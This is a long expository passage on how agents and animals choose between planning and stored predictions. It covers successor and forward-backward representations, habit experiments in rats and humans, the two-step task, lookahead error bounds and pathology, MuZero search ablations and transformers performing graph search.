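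Researchers call this aim zero-shot reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as performing optimally for any reward function without further training, planning or fine-tuning. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that exact forward-backward representations need at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. A grid of 100 squares with four moves from each would need 400, and a continuous environment would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, there are always some rewards for which the predicted values can be wrong by any amount.

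Training can also be unstable, because F predicts the consequences of policies that depend on F. Zheng and colleagues removed this circularity by predicting visits only under the policy that produced the training data. For each new reward, their agent uses those predictions to improve on that policy by one step. This method is less powerful in principle, since one step may not reach the best policy, but it scored 24% higher on average than the original method across ten simulated control domains.

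Some goals can't be written as a sum of rewards over visited states. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives a case in which the best policy chooses uniformly at random, and standard forward-backward representations may fail to find that policy, whatever the reward. The paper extends the method to goals of this kind.

Researchers have used forward-backward models to control simulated humanoids. Meta Motivo, trained by Tirinzoni and colleagues, controls a body with 23 movable parts. It can imitate a motion, reach a pose or maximise a reward, and it is competitive with methods trained for each task. The researchers also trained it to stay close to recorded human movements, because forward-backward models with limited dimensions tend to collapse to a few policies when trained on poor data.

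*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) transferred this approach from simulation to a real Unitree G1 robot with 29 joints. An operator can give the robot a target pose, and the backward network turns it into a task code without any planning. When the resulting behaviour was not good enough, the researchers searched for a better code by testing many variations in a simulator and repeatedly refining the best ones, while keeping the networks' weights fixed.

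The table compares the goals that each kind of stored prediction can serve without search.

| Stored prediction | Goals it can serve | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | only the trained goal | any change in rewards |
| Successor representation of one policy | new rewards in states the policy visits | rewards in states it avoids |
| Successor features with several policies | new weights on the stored features | missing features, or routes that no stored policy takes |
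| Goal-conditioned values | reaching a state similar to the training goals | trade-offs between several rewards |
| Forward-backward representations | single states, and rewards that the d dimensions capture | rewards that they do not capture |

The last two take the goal as an input, as retargetable search does, but they depend on what the agent learned about each goal during training. A change in the layout can make any of these predictions wrong until the agent updates them.

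### Simulating in advance

An agent can sometimes update its stored predictions without new experience. In Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1990, the agent learns stored values and a model of the environment at the same time. Between real steps, it simulates extra steps with the model and updates the stored values as if those steps had happened.

Dyna would correct the error in the fourth row of the maze table. After the agent's runs inside the rooms, the stored values are 7 for room A and 10 for room B, but the doors still have their old values of 10 and 7. With a learning rate of 0.5, one simulated step through each door brings both door values to 8.5, and a second brings them to 7.75 for door A and 9.25 for door B. When the agent is next at S, it only has to compare these two stored values to choose door B. The same procedure can update a successor representation.

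Replay works similarly but uses memories of real steps instead of a model. In this example, old memories are good enough because door A still leads to room A and only the exits have moved. If someone had swapped the rooms behind the doors, replaying old memories would reinforce the mistake.

Both methods do the work of search before the agent has to choose, and save the result. This helps only if the agent has time to rehearse and rehearses the relevant steps. The agent also needs somewhere to save the results, so a network with fixed weights would have to store them somewhere other than its weights.

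Animals may do something similar. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, which are active in particular locations and can later replay sequences of activity. De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, note strong parallels between this and prioritised replay, in which an artificial agent rehearses the most useful experiences first.

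### Tests on people

Classic tests of habit, which reduce the worth of a reward and check whether behaviour changes, cannot distinguish a successor representation from planning, because both adapt. Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) therefore compared changes in rewards with changes in what leads where. In their first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games with three phases:

1. They watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and learned which first picture led to more.
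2. They saw only the middle and last pictures. In some games the two final rewards had swapped places. In others, each middle picture now led to the other sequence's ending. In control games, nothing changed.
3. They rated which of the two first pictures they preferred.

Both changes reversed which first picture was better, so a planner that had learned them would adapt equally well to each. A pure successor representation would adapt only to the swapped rewards, for the same reason that the maze agent failed when the rooms swapped exits. People adapted to both, but significantly more to the change in rewards. They also took longer to answer after a change in the sequence, which is consistent with some extra planning.

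A second experiment tested whether people just find sequences harder to learn than rewards. Eighty-eight people moved through the rooms of a castle, and one condition added a large reward in a place that their learned route avoided, like the 12 at exit C. Only the rewards changed, but a successor representation learned under the old route should still fail to account for the new one. The odds that people switched to the better first move were about 2.2 times as high after an ordinary reward change as after a change in the connections between rooms, and 1.9 times as high as after a large reward was added off their route. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with planning or replay.

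People seem to rely more on stored predictions, and less on planning, when those predictions are still valid. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, had 100 people choose between two islands and then between two boats at the chosen island. A planner values an island by its better boat, while a successor representation values it by the boats the person usually picks there. At intervals, the boats' chances of paying out changed. After changes that left the better boat at each island the same, the successor representation had an estimated weight of 0.60, against 0.40 for planning. After changes that reversed which boat was better, its weight fell to 0.34.

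*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment than Momennejad's, in which 520 people did a longer task set in a virtual bar or apartment. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment version adapted well to new rewards, even in places they had rarely visited. After a change in the connections, however, they switched no more often than in the control condition, which is an important difference from Momennejad's results.

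The coin-tossing agent would show this pattern in the maze, and Musial and colleagues think people may have stored predictions for random choices. Forced choices at the start had taken everyone along each path once. The data also partly fit a planner that learns about rewards faster than about connections. However, people answered faster after the connections changed than after the rewards did, which is hard to reconcile with extra planning. Momennejad's group had found the opposite. The high-risk drinkers did not rely on stored predictions more than the others. Both groups used them less in the bar, where they seemed to depend more on stored values.

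### Rats and people in changing mazes

de Cothi and colleagues tested 9 rats and 18 people on a larger problem. The maze was a square of 10 by 10 sections with a hidden goal, and the researchers removed sections to force detours or put them back to open shortcuts. The rats ran through a real maze for chocolate milk, and the people explored a virtual version for money. Each went through 25 layouts, with ten attempts per layout from different starting points and 45 seconds for each attempt.

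The researchers compared the routes with three simulated agents: one with stored action values, one with a successor representation, and one that planned by tree search with a model it learned as it went. They made each agent follow the same path as the animal or person and calculated how likely the agent would have been to choose each move. The successor representation gave the best fit on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. The agent with stored action values gave the worst fit.

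The successor-representation agent kept learning during the ten attempts, which let it adapt to each new layout. A new layout changes what leads where, and successor representations handle that kind of change badly, so the agent first made mistakes much like those of the agent with stored action values. Within a few attempts, it learned to avoid dead ends. The planner reached the goal more often than the other two agents, but its choices matched those of the rats and people less closely.

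People showed some signs of planning. Their routes were closer to the planner's in the first five attempts at a new layout and closer to the successor representation's in the last five. de Cothi and colleagues suggest that people switch to stored predictions, which take less computation, once they are doing well enough, although the later attempts also required longer and more complex routes. The comparison included only these three agents, and none used replay, which could have helped the agents with stored values or predictions adapt faster.

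## Habits and goal-directed action in animals and people

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects food, or because training has made the sight of the lever trigger pressing. Psychologists call the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit. The two look the same as long as the rat wants the food and the lever delivers it, so experimenters have to change one of these conditions and see whether the rat adjusts.

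### Two tests for a habit

- Outcome devaluation makes the outcome less attractive to the animal.
- Contingency degradation breaks the link between the action and the outcome, for example by delivering food whether or not the rat presses.

Drummond and Niv (2024) relate these tests to an old dispute. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions lead to, in which case they should respond to both changes. In Edward Thorndike's theory, reward only strengthens the link between a situation and a response, so a well-learned response should persist.

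Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard devaluation test around 1981. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters either let it eat as many pellets as it wants or pair the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers anything. If pressing still delivered pellets, the rat could taste them and simply learn to stop. Without them, it can press less only by combining what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the pellets.

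Rats press the lever less for the devalued food after moderate training, but keep pressing after extensive training. The agent with a trained habit similarly kept going to exit D after the reward there was gone.

Lookup policies and stored action values fail this test, while lookahead, planning and successor representations can all pass it.

Brain damage can impair one kind of control and spare the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn to press normally but stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum, or to part of the prefrontal cortex, makes even briefly trained rats insensitive to it.

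Whether an animal acts out of habit depends on more than the amount of training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that pressed a lever for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. But insensitivity developed within six sessions in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), where the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial, providing a clear cue. An animal can also show habitual and goal-directed control at the same time. The rats in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013) kept pressing for a devalued food but went to the food tray less often.

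### Habits are hard to produce in people

Until 2018, only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, for either one day or three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. The three-day group was more likely to keep responding for that snack.

de Wit and colleagues tried five times to get such an effect. In one experiment, 74 students avoided mild electric shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. The other experiments used loud noises, a computer task with rewards, and two repeats of Tricomi's design. Longer training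 did not produce stronger habits in any of them. This also affects the interpretation of research on compulsive disorders, since patients who fail a devaluation test may have weak goal-directed control and quite ordinary habits.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) later reported inducing habits with a game on people's phones. Longer training reduced players' sensitivity to devaluation, although the most engaged players tended to stay goal-directed despite more practice.

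Another approach is to give people less time to respond. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned responses to four pictures, either in one session or over four days. The correct responses to two of the pictures then changed. The four-day group mistakenly gave the old response more often, but only when they had to answer very soon after the picture appeared. With more time, the effect of training disappeared. The habit apparently remained, but slower processing overrode it.

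Time pressure has different effects in different tests of habit. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared a test that changed the correct response with one that devalued the outcome. When the correct response had changed, habitual errors were most common at 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of preparation time and then declined. When the outcome had lost its value, habitual responses became more common with more preparation time. The two tests may therefore measure different things, even though researchers use both to detect habits.

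### Arbitration by uncertainty

A brain with both a planner and a set of stored values needs a way to settle which one controls behaviour. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that each system estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and that the more certain estimate guides the choice.

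This explains why habits take over with practice. A planner makes good use of limited experience, because one observation of where an action leads can improve every plan that includes the action. Stored values learn more slowly, since information about a reward has to pass back one step at a time. But searching through future states introduces errors that further practice doesn't remove. Suppose the planner's typical error settles at 2 points, while the stored value's error is 10 points divided by the square root of the number of trials. The stored value's error is then 5 points after 4 trials, 2 after 25 and 1 after 100, so the stored value would take control after trial 25.

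The account also suggests why visits to the food tray can stay goal-directed when lever presses don't. A tray visit is one step closer to the food than a lever press, so the planner has less to search and makes smaller errors.

A brain that ran its planner just to find out how reliable the planner was would use up most of the time that a habit saves. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed instead that an animal plans only when the expected improvement in its choice is worth the delay. They tested the idea on a simulated rat that pressed a lever and then entered the food tray to get food worth 1, and later changed the food's value to −1. Both theories predict a shift towards habit with training, so the overtraining effect isn't evidence for one over the other.

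### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one measurement per animal, after training. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task that measures signs of planning on every trial. A person first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, but on 30% of trials each leads to the other state. The person then makes a second choice, which may produce a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person needs to keep learning them.

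The informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in state b and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits action A and becomes more likely to repeat it. A planner credits state b, which action B reaches more often. If the reward raises the planner's value for b from 0.5 to 0.6 while a stays at 0.5, the two actions are worth:

- action A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
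- action B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner therefore switches to B. Over many trials, model-free learners repeat whatever choice preceded a reward, while planners repeat a rewarded choice only if it was followed by the usual transition. People who know the rules typically show a mixture of the two patterns.

They gain almost nothing by planning, however. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both kinds of agent at their best settings. The planner won a reward on 55.7% of trials and the model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also found no advantage for planning. Akam and colleagues also simulated a version in which planning helps. In this version, the usual transition occurs on 80% of trials and there is no second choice. The chance of reward is 80% in one state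 and 20% in the other, and these chances swap from time to time. The planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

### Habits that imitate planning

In this improved version, agents that never planned could look like planners. One cause was a statistical bias. When a model-free agent strongly prefers an action, that action is usually correct, and correct actions lead more often to the kinds of trial after which a planner would repeat its choice. The agent repeats the action because it already preferred it, but this looks like planning in a standard analysis. Akam and colleagues removed the error by adding a predictor for whether each choice was correct.

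A second problem was harder to remove. The place where the last reward appeared is a clue to which state is currently better, so an agent can learn four fixed rules:

| Last trial | Next action |
|---|---|
| reward in a | A |
| reward in b | B |
| no reward in a | B |
| no reward in b | A |

This is a lookup policy that takes the previous trial as input. It produces the same pattern of choices as a planner without predicting where either action leads. An analysis of several earlier trials distinguishes it from one, because only the most recent trial affects its choices.

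A more capable agent keeps a running estimate of which state is currently better and has one fixed response for each state it might favor. Its choices depend on many past trials, as a planner's do, and it earned about as much reward as the planner. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two only by fitting detailed models of both to the choices. A later experiment, reported in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021), made such shortcuts useless by occasionally reversing which action usually led to which state.

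Jane Wang and colleagues (2018) used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network on many runs of a two-step task. The network received its last action and reward as inputs. After training, they froze its weights, but it still adapted within each run because its internal activity carried information from one trial to the next. Its choices followed the planner's pattern, although nobody had given it an environment model or a planning algorithm. That pattern alone doesn't show that the network simulated where each action would lead, since the agent with a running estimate and two fixed responses also produces it.

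Wang's group proposed that the prefrontal cortex works in a comparable way, with slow learning in its connections producing a faster kind of learning in its activity. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023) offers some support from mice. The mice needed changes in the connections of one prefrontal region to get better at a task from session to session, but expert mice did not need them to adjust their choices from trial to trial.

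A simplicity penalty can also produce both habitual and goal-directed behavior within one network. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (2024) describes a network with two pathways. One learns a simple default policy, and the other departs from that policy to meet goals. On the two-step task, the default pathway behaved like a model-free learner and the other like a planner.

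### Planning part of the way

The theories of arbitration treat planning and habit as rivals, but a planner can also use stored values as its evaluator. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this plan-until-habit. The agent simulates k steps, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses a stored action value for everything after that:

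Q(s,a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏQ_habit(sₖ,aₖ)

This is pure habit when k = 0 and pure planning when k is large enough. An agent at the start of the two-door maze needs k = 2 to notice that exit D has lost its reward.

The two-step task has no room for an intermediate depth, so Keramati and colleagues added a third stage. Two choices led to one of four final states, only one of which held a reward at any time. Each choice had its usual result 70% of the time. After a reward, the three procedures recommend different first choices on the next trial:

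| First transition | Second transition | Full planning | Plan one step, then habit | Pure habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual | usual | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| usual | unusual | switch | repeat | repeat |
| unusual | usual | switch | switch | repeat |
| unusual | unusual | repeat | switch | repeat |

Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each response and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and plan-until-habit explained the first-stage choices best, without any pure habit. The 0.7-second group relied more on plan-until-habit. At the second stage, where only one step remained, the estimated weight of habit was 0.59 in the 0.7-second group and 0.37 in the 2-second group. The groups were small, and in one of the direct comparisons, on trials after no reward, they did not differ in plan-until-habit.

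People also save effort by ignoring some branches of the tree. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 people make sequences of two to eight moves among six states, pressing one of two buttons for each move. Each move won or lost a known amount. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, too many to check one by one. On half the trials, people had to choose the whole sequence before making any move.

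Huys and colleagues found that people tended to stop evaluating a sequence when it reached a large loss. A loss of 70 points followed by a gain of 140 is worth 70 overall, but someone who stops at the loss scores it at −70. The large loss was 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group. With a loss of 140, there was always an equally good sequence that avoided it, so stopping did not lower the total a person could earn. Stopping sacrificed more points as the loss shrank, yet people stopped just as often. In the best-fitting model, 40 of the 46 participants were more likely to stop after a large loss than elsewhere. Participants also weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this did not explain why they stopped at large losses.

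Stored responses also affected people's choices. One move lost 20 points but made a large gain possible afterward, and people correctly took it 90% of the time when they had at least one more move left. When it was their last move, so that they could no longer reach the gain, they still took it about 40% of the time, although the alternative would have earned them 20 points. A model that combined planning, pruning and learned attraction to states predicted 91% of all choices, compared with 77% for a model of full planning.

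Habits may also be part of plans. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, argue that a goal-directed process chooses between single actions and sequences that practice has joined together. Someone who starts such a sequence tends to finish it without reconsidering, so a habitual first step predicts a habitual second one. In *How Habit Learning Guides Planning* (2025), habits instead help determine which futures a planner considers and how far it follows them.

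### How far people look ahead

Tasks with two or three steps limit how deeply participants can plan. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a board game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 grid. The game has about 10¹⁶ positions, but its rules take a minute to learn.

The researchers fitted a search program to each person's moves. The program scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and extends the most promising line first. It drops weak branches and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. It predicted 41% of the moves made by 40 players, and the squares it examined overlapped with where people looked. The researchers measured planning depth as the length of the best line in the program's search tree.

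Thirty people then played five sessions. Their planning depth increased by about one move and their Elo rating by 90 points. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The players' scoring of positions did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a phone version, planning depth also rose by about one move per hundred games, but their scoring improved too, perhaps because they had started with worse judgement.

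In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the study, Gobet and Waters (2023) connect it to an old argument about whether experts recognise more patterns or search further. Recognition and search may depend on each other. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players remembered the relevant features of a position better, and suggest that faster recognition leaves time to evaluate more positions. But when people had 20 seconds per move instead of 5, they planned further and played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

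The estimated depths of four to six moves include later moves that are only loosely planned, and the estimates fall if the program stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. Depth also varies with the task, so a single figure for human planning depth would be misleading. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people's first attempts at a set of puzzles best matched a planner with the minimum depth each puzzle needed, from one step to eight. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) found that people facing an unfamiliar game rely on quick, shallow simulation.

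### Habits without values

Daw and colleagues modelled a habit as a stored action value, whereas Thorndike saw it as only a link between situation and response. The brain may have both. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues studied mice that heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and had to go left or right for a reward.

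In much of the brain's reward system, the chemical dopamine signals how much better or worse an outcome is than expected. At the tail of the striatum, Greenstreet and colleagues found a signal that instead matched an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the situation predicted it. A simple learning rule of this kind is

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1 − H(s,a)]

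where H is the strength of the link between situation s and the action a that the animal took. Links to the other actions weaken. With α = 0.2, a link that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.6, 0.68 and 0.74 over three repetitions, while the error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.32. Reward appears nowhere in the rule.

The recordings fitted this account. The signal shrank as mice learned the task and grew again when an unfamiliar sound replaced a familiar one, but it did not respond to unexpectedly large or small rewards. Artificially triggering dopamine release there during a choice gradually made mice repeat that choice when they heard the same sound.

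Such a system can't learn a task alone. In simulations, it kept choosing left and right at random because it had done so before. A value-based system could learn alone, and the two together learned faster. Once the value-based system began to choose correctly, the first system strengthened the same responses and eventually took over. This model required no arbiter, because the value-based system's influence on actions faded as rewards became predictable.

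Experiments on the mice supported this handover of control. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew consistently once mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. The resulting lookup policy copies whatever has been controlling behaviour, much as a chess network can learn to copy a search. In this task, though, the system it copied learned values from reward and did not need to plan.

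### The order of learning and the order of evolution

A brain can evidently use several forms of decision-making at once, and behaviour alone often can't show which one produced a particular choice. Lesions, neural recordings and changes to the task's structure provide stronger evidence.

The rats in these experiments start with goal-directed control and later form habits. This order is the reverse of a progression from reactive heuristics to search, but it describes how one animal learns one task with a brain that could already do both, not which ability evolved first. A neural network with random initial weights starts without a working planner, so it need not learn in the same order.

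## Fixed-depth lookahead

One-step lookahead relies on its evaluator for everything after the next state. With fixed-depth lookahead, an agent simulates every sequence of h actions and uses the evaluator only for the state at the end. The score of a sequence is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰV(sₕ)

The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the calculation from the new state. The plan-until-habit model of human choice has the same form and uses a stored action value as its evaluator.

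In the two-door maze, a horizon of h = 2 covers the whole run, so the evaluator contributes nothing:

- door A, then exit C: 0 + 0 = 0
- door A, then exit D: 0 + 10 = 10
- door B, then exit E: 0 + 7 = 7
- door B, then exit F: 0 + 2 = 2

The agent goes through door A and collects 10. When it used one-step lookahead with the rough evaluator, which scored room A at 4 and room B at 6, it chose door B and got 7.

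### How much a longer horizon helps

*How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) treats h-step lookahead as one-step lookahead with a better evaluator. The deeper levels of the search replace each state's score with the highest available sum of the reward and the next state's discounted score, as in Bellman's equation. In the maze, one round of this changes the scores from 4 and 6 to 10 and 7, and one-step lookahead then picks the right door.

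This limits how much value the agent can lose. Suppose the evaluator's score for every state is within ε of the true value.

1. Each round of replacement multiplies the next state's score by γ, and its error along with it. After h − 1 rounds, the scores are within γʰ⁻¹ε of the true values.
2. The final comparison multiplies by γ once more, so the score of each action is within γʰε of its true value. The agent might overrate a bad action by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so a single choice can cost up to 2γʰε.
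3. The agent might make such a mistake at every step. The total loss is then at most 2γʰε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which gives

lost value ≤ 2γʰε / (1 − γ)

The table uses γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and four actions per state.

| Horizon | Largest possible loss | Sequences to score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 16 |
| 10 | about 7 | about 1 million |
| 29 | about 0.9 | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Each extra step lowers the bound by 10% and multiplies the number of sequences by four. Halving the evaluator's error would halve the bound at any horizon. To match that with lookahead, the agent would have to search seven steps further and score over 16,000 times as many sequences. With γ = 0.99, each extra step lowers the bound by only 1%.

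Lookahead takes less computation if many sequences pass through the same states. Efroni and colleagues point out that an agent can then work backwards through the states once for each step of the horizon, so the computation grows only in proportion to h.

The bound describes the worst case, and the actual loss may be zero. According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy however poor the evaluator is, provided γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states and actions. The agent only has to rank the best action first, which it will do once the errors in its scores are less than half the gap between the best action and the next best.

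The bound also assumes a perfect environment model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends it to learned models. In the version in *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), the model's errors accumulate over the simulated steps, while the evaluator's error is still multiplied by γʰ. A longer horizon therefore makes the agent depend less on its evaluator and more on its environment model.

Training the evaluator alongside the lookahead can make the evaluator less accurate. An obvious method is to follow the lookahead's choices for m steps, add up the rewards, and use the old evaluator for the rest. Efroni and colleagues proved that this can multiply the evaluator's largest error by γᵐ + γʰ, which is 1.71 when γ = 0.9, m = 1 and h = 2. They instead reuse the improved scores that the search has already computed. Under a condition on the starting evaluator and policy, the factor is then at most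 γʰ, or 0.81 in this example.

### When searching deeper makes choices worse

Around 1980, Dana Nau and others found artificial games in which searching deeper produced worse moves, contrary to what game programmers generally expect. This effect is now called lookahead pathology.

Suppose a game can only end in a win or a loss, and an evaluator misjudges 10% of positions. If a player has two possible moves and both lose, looking one move ahead will make the current position look like a win whenever the evaluator misjudges either resulting position. This happens 19% of the time, so looking ahead is less reliable here than evaluating the current position directly. With ten losing moves, the error rate rises to 65%.

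Lookahead does better in won positions. If both moves win, the player overlooks the win only when the evaluator misjudges both results, which happens 1% of the time. Whether lookahead reduces errors overall depends on the game. Suppose there are always two moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the player to move can win 62% of positions at every level. If the evaluator's errors are independent, lookahead raises the share of misjudged positions from 10% without search to 14% at a depth of two and 19% at a depth of four.

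*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues, who found that pathology was most pronounced under three conditions:

- Each position offers many moves.
- Nearby positions have unrelated values.
- The evaluator can give only a few distinct scores.

Pathology should therefore weaken or disappear in games with fewer moves, more similar neighbouring positions and finer scores. Chess has many moves, but a player who is a queen ahead is usually still a queen ahead after the next move, and chess evaluators distinguish many degrees of advantage. Nau and colleagues found that pathology was not widespread in real games, although it occurred in parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah.

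The bound on lost value is consistent with pathology because it limits only the worst possible loss. It gives no limit in games without discounting, where γ = 1.

Researchers have also observed pathology in problems with a single agent. Suppose each exit in the maze leads to a long corridor with the reward at its end, and the evaluator scores the rooms correctly, at 10 and 7, but scores the corridor behind exit F at 12 instead of 2. One-step lookahead chooses door A because it uses the room scores, while two-step lookahead uses the corridor scores and chooses door B. An agent that takes the highest of many scores is especially likely to pick one that is too high.

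### How much depth mattered in MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), is a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment instead of starting with the rules. Its tree search uses a learned policy to decide which actions to explore and a learned evaluator to score the states it reaches.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested how much MuZero's search contributed in eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0% and the full MuZero got 100%. A version that used one step of lookahead in training and no search during play had a median score of 47%. With full search in training and still none during play, the median rose to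 90%, so search during play added only the last 10 points. Most of the benefit was therefore amortised, meaning that search during training improved a policy that later worked without it.

Hamrick and colleagues tested the effect of search depth by limiting the search during training to one, two, three or five steps, or leaving it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. The limit made little difference in most tasks. Deeper search helped in Ms. Pacman, Sokoban, Go and a control task called Acrobot, but two steps gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. In a simplified version of Pacman, deep search made the agent worse.

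Changing the search method had a much larger effect. MuZero's policy normally steers the search towards plausible actions. Hamrick and colleagues replaced this search with a breadth-first search that tries every action, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, choosing actions by comparing the evaluator's scores for all of them was substantially worse than using the policy alone, even with a perfect simulator as the environment model. The researchers suggest that the evaluator was inaccurate for actions the policy rarely took. If so, an evaluator can work well on familiar states but still be too inaccurate to compare every action.

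In new situations, search also only partly replaced training. In unfamiliar Pacman mazes, planning with a perfect simulator helped somewhat, but the agent still scored much lower than one trained on those mazes.

Hamrick and colleagues caution that many popular test environments may not require much planning. Search during play helped strongly only in Acrobot and Go. Later work on chess found larger benefits, such as Leela's rating gain from tree search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025) studied thousands of difficult puzzles that Leela's policy network gets wrong, and found that the tree search that produces the network's training data devoted an average of 93% of its effort to the correct move.

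### Fitting a horizon into one forward pass

In MuZero and full chess engines, ordinary code runs the search and calls the network repeatedly. A network that looks ahead within a single forward pass has to spread the steps across its layers. If each layer advances the search by one step, the horizon can't exceed the number of layers. Some problems allow a much longer horizon.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) analyses transformers that find a path through a network of nodes joined by one-way links. The input lists every link, the start node and the goal node, and the transformer writes out the nodes it visits one at a time. It uses depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise goes back to the previous node.

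Even a basic part of this, finding where the only link from a given node leads, is difficult for a one-layer transformer. The input gives the source and target of each link as separate tokens. A single layer has no earlier step in which to join them, so it must bring information about all the links to the position that produces the answer. Ma and Sojoudi proved that the layer's number of attention heads, multiplied by its width and numerical precision, must therefore grow in proportion to N² when there are many links.

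With two layers, the first can copy each link's source onto its target, and the second can find the links that start at the current node. It gives unvisited neighbours a higher score than the previous node and cancels the scores of neighbours it has already visited. This performs all of depth-first search with a size proportional to N log N, where N is the number of nodes. For 1,000 nodes, N log₂ N is about 10,000, compared with a million for N².

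Further layers let the transformer check which neighbours lead to the goal before it moves. A transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can do this with a horizon of 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³:

1. The first layer joins the source and target of each link.
2. The second layer stores, for the nodes at both ends of each link, the set of nodes within one step.
3. Each middle layer doubles the reach of these sets. If A and B are the nodes one step from X, combining the sets stored for A and B adds everything two steps from X. Repeating the operation extends the reach to four steps, then eight.
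4. The last layer checks whether the goal is in the set of any unvisited neighbour and, if so, moves to such a neighbour.

This leaves k − 3 layers for doubling, so the sets reach 2ᵏ⁻³ steps beyond each neighbour, and the move to the neighbour adds one more. Six layers give a horizon of 9 and ten layers give 129. With four links from each node, there are 4¹²⁹ possible sequences of 129 steps. The transformer doesn't have to score each one because it stores only which nodes can be reached, not the paths to them.

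The method tests only whether the goal is within the horizon, so if several neighbours qualify, the transformer takes the first in a fixed order, which may not be on the shortest path. The method also needs a list of all the links and a width proportional to the number of nodes. Chess has far too many positions for this, so a chess network would have to look ahead in some other way. The construction proves only that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training would find them.

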